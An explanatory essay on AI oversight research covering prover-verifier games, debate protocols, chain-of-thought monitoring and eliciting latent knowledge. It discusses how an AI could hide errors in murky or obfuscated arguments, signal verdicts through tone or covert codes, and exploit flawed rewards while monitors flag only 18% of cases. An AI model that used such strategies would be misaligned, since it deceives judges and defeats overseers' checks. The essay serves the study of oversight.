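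The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The size of the tax depends on which version of the correctness-only model is used for comparison. That model was more legible earlier in training, and a developer could have stopped there, although Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Their prover also had to work out its answer in the same text that had to convince the judge. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into readable text.

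Kim and Lee first trained a solver, based on the small model Llama 2 7B, for correctness alone and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution for a weaker judge. In its "faithful" role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its "sneaky" role, it received the right answer and had to argue for a different one.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
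|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator was designed to keep the solver's answer and did so in 99.8% of cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% figure is more informative because it comes from an independent rerun of the original method, which showed a larger loss of accuracy than the original did.

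However, the rerun differed from the original in its models and training algorithms, and in giving the sneaky prover the right answer. It also ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the single prover having no space to reason before writing its solution. If so, a private scratchpad might recover much of the accuracy without a second model.

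Separating the two jobs also removes the incentive to make obvious mistakes on purpose, because the solver earns reward only for being right and the translator loses reward if it changes the answer. A developer could then reward the translator for making wrong answers look weak without giving the system a reason to produce more of them. Yeh and colleagues separate tone from answering in a similar way. They leave the original model unchanged and rewrite its answers afterwards so that the hedges match a calibrated estimate of confidence.

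### How the translator presents a wrong solution

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, so it matters how the translator presents the solver's mistakes. In Kim and Lee's theory, a faithful explanation always gets a higher reward for being more convincing, even when the solution is wrong. They note in their proof that in that case the faithful and sneaky translators both have the task of misleading the judge.

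The experiments used a reward with the sign changed. Let d now be the judge's score relative to the group average, measured in standard deviations. A faithful explanation that scores above average earns d if the solver was right and −d if it was wrong. One that scores at or below average earns −2 in both cases. This looks very close to a reward for making wrong answers unconvincing, and among above-average explanations of a wrong solution, the less convincing ones lose less.

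The flat penalty undoes this. Kim and Lee compared four explanations at a time, and none of four numbers can be more than √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations above their average. Even the most convincing explanation of a wrong solution therefore loses less than 2, while a plainly weak one always loses 2. As with the signed relative reward, the translator does best by making a wrong solution look slightly better than average. Removing the flat penalty for wrong solutions would fix the incentive, but nobody knows how that would affect training.

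Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people, but they report that the explanations became shorter and more structured. In an example they print, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The final faithful and sneaky translators both work out 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, but the faithful one then answers 168 and the sneaky one 126. The explanations differ only in their last line, and neither includes the addition that would show a reader which answer is right. One example proves little, but this one suggests that a short, tidy explanation isn't necessarily easy to check.

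### Newer evidence about legibility

The finding that correctness training harms legibility came from 2024 models and one easy set of problems. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 12 openly available models that reason before they answer. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems, gave growing portions of each to two much weaker models, and measured how often those models reached the right answer.

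More accurate models tended to help the weaker ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and ranked 11th for helpfulness to weaker models. But Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, with nearly the same accuracy, was third in helpfulness.

This comparison can't show that training for correctness caused the difference, because the models differ in many ways besides accuracy. It also used only reasoning that led to right answers, so it measures something like completeness and doesn't directly test whether a weak reader would reject a wrong solution. In a separate test, the helpfulness scores gave some indication of how well weak models could check mathematical and logical reasoning, but were less informative for reasoning that relied on facts.

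A training experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for correctness on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to another model, which tried to work out the answer once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own if both attempts gave the same result.

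Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. The cause seems to differ from the one in the OpenAI experiment, where solutions grew long and convoluted. Here, the model often learned shortcuts that didn't need written reasoning, and its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the model's own answer, training without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. Sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

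Yu and colleagues then added rewards for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that the model's answer depended on. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched training on correctness alone. This suggests that the legibility tax isn't inevitable. But their test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing, and they deliberately chose a strong model as the reader. Kirchner and colleagues found the tax when they trained a prover to satisfy a far weaker judge, which is closer to the position of a person checking a very capable AI.

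## When does an AI make an answer hard to check instead of plainly weak?

An AI that expects to be wrong may prefer an explanation that the judge can't follow. If the error is hard to find, the judge may believe the answer more than they would if the explanation were clear. Whether this works depends first on what the judge concludes from not understanding the explanation.

### Why hiding evidence shouldn't pay

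*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold evidence about a product but can't fake it. In Grossman's example, a box holds up to 100 apples and only the seller knows how many. If the label promises at least six, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

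The same reasoning applies to an AI whose reward rises with v. Suppose it gives four equally common kinds of answer, with a 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 chance of being right. It can show working that lets the judge verify which kind an answer is. If it never shows working, the judge sets v to the average, 0.475, for every answer. The AI then gains by showing its working for the 0.9 and 0.6 answers. Only the two weaker kinds now lack working, so the judge lowers v for those to 0.2, and the AI gains by showing its working for the 0.3 answers too. The judge then sets v to 0.1 for any answer without working. Economists call this process unravelling.

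If an AI were rewarded only for being convincing, a Bayesian judge would learn nothing from cheap talk, meaning claims the judge can't check. When the AI can present checkable evidence, the same reward gives it a reason to show everything. Checkable evidence also removes the babbling equilibrium, in which the judge ignores whatever the AI says. Milgrom dismisses a similar outcome, in which a buyer ignores every report, as unnatural because a buyer who receives a precise report and knows it is true has no reason to ignore it.

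However, Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer notices when the seller is withholding something. A judge can see that a proof skips a step, but not that the AI left out a test it ran and failed.

The buyer must also be able to absorb all the data. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of it, and the seller reports the most favourable pieces. An AI that ran 20 independent tests but could report only three would report its three best results. The judge would still learn that the other 17 were no better than the worst of those three.

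### When right answers are hard to follow too

Some true claims take too much work to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers but would have to give a patient about four years of medical training to explain how. When explanations fail, Grossman suggests a warranty that pays out if something observable goes wrong later. A penalty for convincing errors works much like this warranty, except that the developer sets the terms and can apply it only where an answer key exists.

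*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is bad stays silent, and the buyer can't tell this seller from an honest one whose test was inconclusive.

An AI gains more by making its wrong answers hard to follow when many of its right answers are unavoidably hard to follow too. Suppose 70 of its 100 answers are right, and it makes all 30 wrong ones hard to follow. If only five right answers are hard to follow, a Bayesian judge gives a hard-to-follow answer a 5 in 35 chance of being right, or about 0.14. If the subject is so difficult that all 70 are, the judge gives it a 0.7 chance. Unclear writing therefore protects errors best on difficult subjects, where people most need an AI's help.

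A judge can't solve this by distrusting every complex answer. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2020), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, find that complex products aren't necessarily low-quality. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, describe evidence that company managers use complex reports sometimes to obscure information and sometimes to convey it.

### Judges who aren't sceptical enough

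Unravelling also fails if judges don't treat silence or confusion as bad news. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) describes a laboratory game in which senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, which was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

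*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which senders could withhold information. Senders tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, and receivers weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing. The players got no immediate feedback about earlier rounds, just as people who use chatbots seldom learn which answers were wrong.

A developer could require the AI to present its evidence in a precise form. Deversi and colleagues tested a similar rule in an experiment where senders used vague statements to fool less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precision made messages easier to interpret, and although fewer senders disclosed anything, the less sophisticated receivers did better overall.

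### Why a good record can encourage complexity

Even a fully rational judge may become easier to persuade when an answer is hard to understand. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a sender who knows whether a product is good or bad and wants a receiver to approve it. The sender chooses how complex to make its report. The receiver decides how closely to read the report, knowing that a more complex one takes more effort to understand, then forms an impression and accepts or rejects the product. Senders with bad products choose the same complexity as senders with good ones, because any other choice would reveal that their product is bad.

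When a receiver is inclined to reject a product, senders with good products keep their reports simple, because the receiver will accept only after learning something good about the product. A receiver inclined to accept will do so unless the report reveals a problem, and a report that the receiver barely understands seldom reveals one.

The table applies the paper's formula for normally distributed impressions to a judge who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The gap is the number of standard deviations between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make.

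| Explanation | Gap | Judge expects 70% right: right / wrong answers accepted | Judge expects 30% right: right / wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 99% / 4% | 96% / 1% |
| Partly clear | 2 | 92% / 28% | 72% / 8% |
| Murky | 0.6 | 96% / 87% | 13% / 4% |

The trusting judge accepts 87% of wrong answers when the explanation is murky. It also accepts slightly more right answers with a murky explanation than with a partly clear one, so even an AI that is right may have an incentive to use one that is murky. A fully clear explanation would get still more right answers accepted, but the judge may be unable to follow the subject that well. Accordingly, Perez-Richet and Prady's sufficient condition for excess complexity is a limit on how much the receiver can understand even with close reading.

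The distrustful judge is unlikely to accept even a right answer if its explanation is murky. An AI therefore gains most from murky writing once it has a good record, because the record makes the judge more inclined to accept. However, the sender in this model is rewarded only for acceptance, and a penalty for accepted errors could remove the gain.

### What a murky error earns

Suppose an AI knows its answer is wrong. A murky version would leave the judge at v = 0.7, while a clear version would let the judge see the flaw and leave them at v = 0.1. If g(v) = −v², the murky version earns −0.49 and the clear one −0.01, so the AI does better by being clear.

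Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 1 whenever v is above 0.5, perhaps because users approve of any answer they think is more likely right than wrong. The murky version now scores 0.51, while the clear one still scores −0.01. Any bonus above 0.48 would be enough for the murky version to score higher.

A bonus of kv, which rises steadily with belief, has to be larger to have this effect. When the AI raises v from a to b, it loses b² − a² and gains k(b − a), so it comes out ahead only if k is greater than a + b, which is 0.8 here. The bonus of 0.08v that left a Bayesian judge with four levels of confidence is far too small to make the AI hide this error. A bonus with a cut-off is more dangerous, because a small rise in v can earn all of it.

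The bonus also gives an unsure AI an incentive to make its answer hard to check. Suppose an AI is 60% sure of its answer, and clear working would move the judge's v to 0.95 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A murky version would leave v at 0.6 in both cases. Under the Brier-based scheme, clear working earns about 0.59 on average and the murky version 0.36, because the judge's own checking makes v more accurate. With a bonus of 1 for any v above 0.5, clear working earns about 1.19 and the murky version 1.36, because clear working loses the bonus if it exposes an error.

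Even without a bonus for being believed, an AI may have no reason to make its errors clear. Suppose the penalty applies only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, say at v of 0.5 or more. Then neither a murky error at v = 0.4 nor a clear one at v = 0.1 is penalized. The correctness-gated reward from the prover-verifier experiments has a similar flaw, because it gives a wrong answer the same penalty however convincing it is.

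### Reasoning that doesn't mention the reward

Developers might catch such strategies by using another model to monitor the chain of thought that many models write before answering. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether this works when a reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained three open models on the tasks below, and trained control versions on rewards that matched the task.

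| Task | Intended behaviour | Behaviour the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that exploited the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit | 100% |
| Scoring two responses that people liked equally | Score them equally | Prefer the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Programming | Pass every test | Pass some tests and fail at least one | 59–67% |

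A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. On the writing task, models mostly reasoned about staying within the length limit, then wrote up to three times as much as it allowed. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor helped somewhat on writing and programming but not on scoring, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

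The reward depended only on the output, so it gave the models no direct incentive to conceal anything in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt think the models mainly reason about their prompts while still learning to produce whatever earns a high reward. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing in it contradicted the reward, didn't generally make the problem visible to the monitor.

A leftover bonus for being believed is also a flawed reward, because the developer wants an honest answer. A model could therefore learn to write errors that are hard to check without mentioning this strategy in its reasoning. But the rewards in this experiment were much cruder than a small bonus for being believed, so the 18% figure is weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss a subtler strategy.

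Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. Another language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and describes what seems to earn a higher reward. The developer then restarts training, adds this description to half the prompts, and trains the model to reason the same way without it. Some models then wrote reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor flagged 85% of the outputs that exploited the reward. It also raised more false alarms about control models, particularly on the scoring task. The models still exploited the reward in 79% of outputs, down from 87%, so the remedy is mainly useful for showing developers that the reward needs fixing.

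### Errors that nobody can find

An AI may also fail to show its error because it doesn't know where the error is. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The whole proof then has only a 37% chance of being right. The AI can report that figure, but it can't point to a weak step because every step looks almost certain.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could hide a false claim in a large argument. In their form of debate, one side breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check. With ten smaller claims at each of three stages, the argument ends in 1,000 simple claims. If one of them is false and neither side knows which, an opponent who picks at random will find it in only one of every 1,000 debates on average.

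Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, although every sentence in them may be clear. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares them to code that a programmer submits as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are.

A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes explains that it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and delicate. A useful test would be whether the debaters could quickly find a flaw if there were one. Barnes gives the example of an argument about whether a number is prime, where the debaters know enough mathematics to tell quickly whether a proposed step is right.

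### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and Irving, with Georgios Piliouras, designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, argues for a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely its parts are to be true. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or right.
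4. That smaller claim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit the probability he gave the claim they came from. In round k, Alice gains an amount proportional to rᵏ if the estimates are inconsistent with that probability in the direction she predicted, and loses the same amount if they aren't. She gets 0 if she said Bob's earlier estimate was right. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Because r is greater than 2, each round carries more weight than all earlier rounds combined.

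Suppose Alice's claim is true but Bob gives it only a 10% chance. To stay consistent, he has to underestimate some of the smaller claims too, and Alice can keep choosing one of those. Eventually Bob gives honest estimates that contradict his earlier ones, or the judge checks the last claim and finds it true. In either case, Alice wins that round.

If Alice's claim is false and nobody can find the flaw, Bob only needs estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that he can find these efficiently with computing power similar to hers. Alice's guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, so she earns about zero on average. She can guarantee herself a positive reward by being honest and right, so honesty is her best strategy.

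This guarantee holds only for honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of them right. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, treat the steps as independent, and give the claim only a 37% chance without contradicting himself. His estimate for each step is off by just 0.1 percentage points, so Alice has no large error to point out.

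Independent pieces of evidence make an argument more stable. If a claim has three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to hold up, and any two are enough, it has a 97% chance of being true. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable version of an argument exists whenever the simple claims that the judge checks have enough independent evidence. It is unclear how many real questions meet this condition, or whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

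The scoring may also be hard to use in training. If arguments only have to withstand errors of up to 0.1, r must be at least 10, meaning each round counts at least ten times as much as the one before. The tenth round then counts at least a billion times as much as the first. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that the exact protocol may be too restrictive for practical training.

### What critics dispute

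Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thinks it shouldn't do much to change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be right, and Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should matter to people who hadn't realized that the danger is losing honest arguments rather than accepting dishonest ones. They mostly disagree about how much was already known. The protocol protects against false claims, but an AI with a true argument that is long and delicate may still be unable to win.

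Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the two need to have similar abilities, for example by being copies of the same model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The judge's biases are another problem. If people tend to believe pleasant claims, Bob may have to choose between contradicting the judge and contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias can undermine the method before the debate begins. His example was AI systems doing safety research, since people like to be optimistic that a new safety method will work.

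### Trying it on language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages, with stronger models standing in for the judge. They trained the estimator to predict which smaller claims the judge would call true, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Its prover earned a mostly negative average reward and barely changed from the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a printed debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% even though it had the passage.

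Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and they consider the failures structural. But the theory is about well-chosen parts, so models that can't break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of it. The experiment also rewarded the estimator for matching the judge's verdicts, while the protocol requires the estimator's reward to be the opposite of the prover's. Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation. They used shallow debates and never measured obfuscation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would stop it.

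A better test would include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, though Guan and Hou recommend trying this only after the estimator has learned to give accurate probabilities. Irving thinks that follow-up experiments on debate and similar methods have generally been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes would use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each case, and would check whether they reach the right answer almost every time. A method that beats a baseline on average could still miss most of the errors an AI has hidden well.

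## When does the AI's style give away the verdict without an argument?

A judge who can't follow an argument may still guess from the AI's style whether its answer is right. If an AI sounds firm whenever it thinks it is right and hedges whenever it thinks it is wrong, the judge can accept the firm answers and reject the hedged ones without reading the reasoning. This is called label leakage, because the style reveals the label, "right" or "wrong", that the argument was supposed to help the judge work out.

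Rewards based on the ground truth encourage the AI to signal the verdict through style. The combined scheme rewards a high v on right answers and a low v on wrong ones, whether the judge reached that v by checking the steps or by noticing the tone. Learning to use a consistent tone is also much easier than learning to write an argument that a weak reader can check. If the developer trains the judge on the same labels, the signal doesn't need an ordinary meaning. As in cheap talk, any habit the judge learns to recognize will work, such as numbering the steps only in right answers.

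### How tone crowds out checking

Suppose an AI answers half of its questions correctly and can tell whether it is right 90% of the time. It sounds firm when it thinks it is right and hedges otherwise. A judge who follows the tone decides correctly 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a judge who ignores the tone and checks the argument.

If the AI's tone is reliable enough, a judge who uses both the tone and the argument makes the same decisions as one who uses the tone alone. Suppose a firm tone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right, and the judge's check of the argument is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If a firm answer's argument looks wrong, the failed check multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7. That leaves about 3.9 to 1, or a probability v ≈ 0.79 that the answer is right, so the judge still accepts it. If a hedged answer's argument looks right, v is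 about 0.21, so the judge still rejects it.

Checking still makes the beliefs of a judge who knows the tone slightly more accurate, lowering the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.084. Without the tone, checking lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.21. The incentive to learn to check is therefore about a seventh as large when the judge knows the tone, and training noise could easily hide it.

The table shows what happens later, assuming that arguments stay equally easy to check.

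| Situation | Right answers that sound firm | Wrong answers that sound firm | Judge who follows tone | Judge who checks arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% correct | 70% correct |
| New questions, where the AI can tell if it is right only 60% of the time | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% correct | 70% correct |
| AI that always sounds firm | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% correct | 70% correct |

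On the new questions, the judge who follows tone still gives firm answers a 0.9 probability of being right, although only 60% of them are. That judge's average squared error is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the AI and assigning 0.5 to everything.

### A tiny classifier that could spot the sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues looked for leakage of the verdict in their prover-verifier experiments. An ordinary AI can reveal only its own estimate of p, but their prover could also reveal its role, because it was told whether to be helpful or sneaky. From the second round on, the judge could score well just by recognizing the role.

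The researchers saved the prover every 400 training steps. For each saved version, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Under the signed relative reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but in the last round it stayed near 0.5. Under the correctness-gated reward, the two roles were easy to tell apart in every round.

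The difference between the rewards may explain this. Under the signed relative reward, the sneaky prover has to write in a style the judge accepts before being wrong earns it anything. Under the correctness-gated reward, being wrong comes first, and the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly. Once the two provers' styles have separated, a judge can reject the sneaky prover's solutions by their style, without finding an error. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such examples do nothing to make the judge more robust.

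That remains a hypothesis, because they didn't test whether the judge relied on style. The classifier also identified roles rather than right and wrong answers, and a larger model might have found subtler differences after the tiny one could only guess. Still, the tell faded where the sneaky role had a strong reason to copy the accepted style. An AI under the combined scheme has no such reason, because it gains by keeping the two styles distinct, so the reward doesn't discourage the code.

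### The same failure in older research

Researchers had already seen a simpler form of this problem in selective rationalization, where one model picks a few words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The chosen words are supposed to explain the classification, but the two models share a goal, so they can develop a code for the answer instead. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a model that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second model can then classify every text correctly from the word's position, even though the word doesn't explain the classification.

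Something similar happened with beer reviews. Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, and an existing system tended to pick out the colour words. It apparently used some colours to signal good reviews and others to signal bad ones. This code didn't carry over well to reviews outside the training set, where the system was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

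The proposed remedy adds a third model that tries to classify the text from the words left out. The model choosing the words loses reward if the third model succeeds, which discourages it from sending "yellow" and leaving out "pretty gross". The leak was worst when the choosing model received a predicted label in advance, much as Kirchner and colleagues' prover received its role. In that case, classification was 87.0% accurate from the chosen words and 85.8% accurate from the leftover words. With the third model, the figures were 85.3% and 73.6%, so the remedy helped but still left a lot of information outside the explanation.

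*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to measure leaks in written explanations. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, usually another model, then tries to predict that answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from it alone. The researchers calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves the observer's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results. A model therefore can't get a high score just by restating its answer.

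They estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, but they don't consider leakage bad in itself. This is reasonable for their kind of leak, since an argument for an answer reveals which answer it supports without necessarily revealing whether that answer is right.

Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, so training on such ratings would probably encourage leaks. They also tried penalizing leakage during training. In one case this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75%, but the adjusted score improved by a statistically significant amount in only one of four comparisons.

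### Why the order of moves matters

A prover-verifier game fails if the prover moves first, and *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* shows that the timing of the question also matters. Of eight possible orders, only three have an equilibrium in which the verifier checks proofs reliably. In all three, the verifier chooses a strategy before seeing the question.

A judge who already knows the question and its label can give the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover and the judge choose at the same time, reliable checking and ignoring the prover are both equilibria. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees that the judge checks, but only if the judge chooses first.

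The paper also warns that a judge can be highly accurate during training because it has learned to recognise something in the prover's behaviour that gives away the right answer. The paper tests for this by freezing the judge and continuing to train the prover to get claims accepted, including false ones. In one toy task, the judge had to identify the colour of a plus sign hidden in a small image, but it could see only part of the image and the prover told it where to look. A judge trained with a cooperative prover, which always supported the right answer, accepted every false claim in this test. A judge trained against a prover that argued for one answer regardless of the truth rejected at least 99% of them.

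### The case for a reliable tell

If an AI's style reliably shows whether its answer is right, that style is a form of honest confidence, which proper scoring rules are meant to produce. In the example above, a judge on familiar questions does much better by following the tone than by checking the arguments. Where no reader can check the argument, the AI's confidence may be the only useful information.

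A tell can also expose deliberate errors. In Kirchner and colleagues' first round, a tiny classifier could have picked out nearly all the sneaky solutions without doing any mathematics. But adding such a classifier to the reward gives the AI an incentive to remove the tell, so it is safer to use the classifier only for monitoring.

However, tone can't reveal an error the AI doesn't know about. On the training questions, 50 wrong answers sound firm, and a judge who follows tone accepts all of them. Checking the arguments would flag about 35 of those errors, along with 135 of the 450 right answers that sound firm. A reviewer who rechecked those 170 answers could therefore catch most of the errors the AI had missed.

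Tone is also easy to fake. Fooling a judge who checks arguments takes more work, because the AI needs an argument whose flaw is hard to find. A stylistic tell does little harm if the judge could reach the right verdict without it, and developers can test this.

### Removing the argument or the tone

To test whether a judge relies on the AI's tone, researchers can remove the argument and keep the tone, or keep the argument and rewrite every answer in the same neutral style. A stricter test swaps the tones, giving a hedged tone to answers the AI believes and a firm tone to answers it doubts. The table shows how accurate the two judges from the example would be on the training questions.

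| What the judge sees | Judge who follows tone | Judge who checks arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 90% | 70% |
| Argument deleted, tone kept | 90% | 50% |
| Argument kept, tone neutral | 50% | 70% |
| Tones swapped | 10% | 70% |

Deleting the argument is fairly easy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did something similar when they hid the answers to make their judge attend to tone. Neutralizing the tone is harder, because length and layout can also reveal the verdict. Some hedges are also part of the argument. "This step assumes that n is even" may sound hesitant, but removing it could hide a flaw. A model that rewrites the answers might also correct their errors, so someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

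A judge might also do badly on altered answers just because they look unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly hiding either the question or the explanation while training their observer. A developer could also train a new judge on each altered version of the answers. If a new judge reaches 90% accuracy from tone alone, then tone gives away the verdict, even if the current judge doesn't use it.

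### Whose truth leaks?

All of these tests measure accuracy against the labels, and the labels may be wrong. If graders supply the labels, an AI under a proper scoring rule does best by setting v to q instead of p, where q is the chance that the graders will mark its answer right.

Random grading mistakes do limited damage. If graders mark one answer in ten wrongly, regardless of the answer, then an answer with probability p of being correct is marked correct with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. An AI that is 95% sure makes its answer look 86% likely, and more probable answers still look more convincing. Misconceptions that graders share do more damage. If graders would mark a true but surprising answer right only 20% of the time, an AI that is 95% sure of it does best by making it look 20% likely. The AI's style then reflects what the graders believe. The tests above would not reveal this problem,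 because they treat a judge who agrees with the graders as accurate.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a general version of this problem. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, and a developer uses it to choose plans that lead to good-looking pictures. Some plans might tamper with the camera so that the picture looks good whatever happens. To predict the picture, the model may need to represent the tampering internally, so in a sense it has information that the camera doesn't show. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

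The report's main example is an AI guarding a diamond. A developer could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the AI's internal state, using cases where people know whether the diamond is safe. A good reporter would translate what the AI represents into words, while a bad one would predict what a person looking at the camera image would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that if the labels contain even one human mistake, training favours the bad reporter, which reproduces the mistake. Even with perfect labels, training can't distinguish the two reporters, a difficulty critics also raised about confessions. The reporters give different answers when a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

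Labels from a better-informed person, like the planted cases proposed for confessions, rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies the better-informed person, who could still miss a trick that only the AI understands. Another idea is to favour simpler reporters, because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is and only needs to translate that knowledge. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translation could be more complicated than imitating a person.

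Christiano, Cotra and Xu's organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and the counterexamples to them. One popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, on the theory that true answers would be more useful. In the counterexample, the reporter varies its phrasing and syntax to leak information to the other AI while telling people nothing. Removing stylistic variation, or allowing only a few possible answers, prevents the simplest version of this, but the reporter might still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

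Examining a model's internal activations may help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. But the researchers had built in these errors and given them an obvious trigger. A misconception that a model learned from its graders might be harder to separate from the right answer in its activations.

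### A reward that needs no labels

Peer prediction removes graders from the reward entirely. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing, where nobody knows the right answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Several AIs answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one AI's answer before and after reading another's. The AI whose answer the expert reads earns the change in the logarithm of that probability:

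reward = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If reading an answer raises the expert's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the AI that wrote it gets a reward of about 0.47. If the probability falls to 0.3, the reward is about -0.51. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict how others will get it wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it can do little to help predict a better-informed answer.

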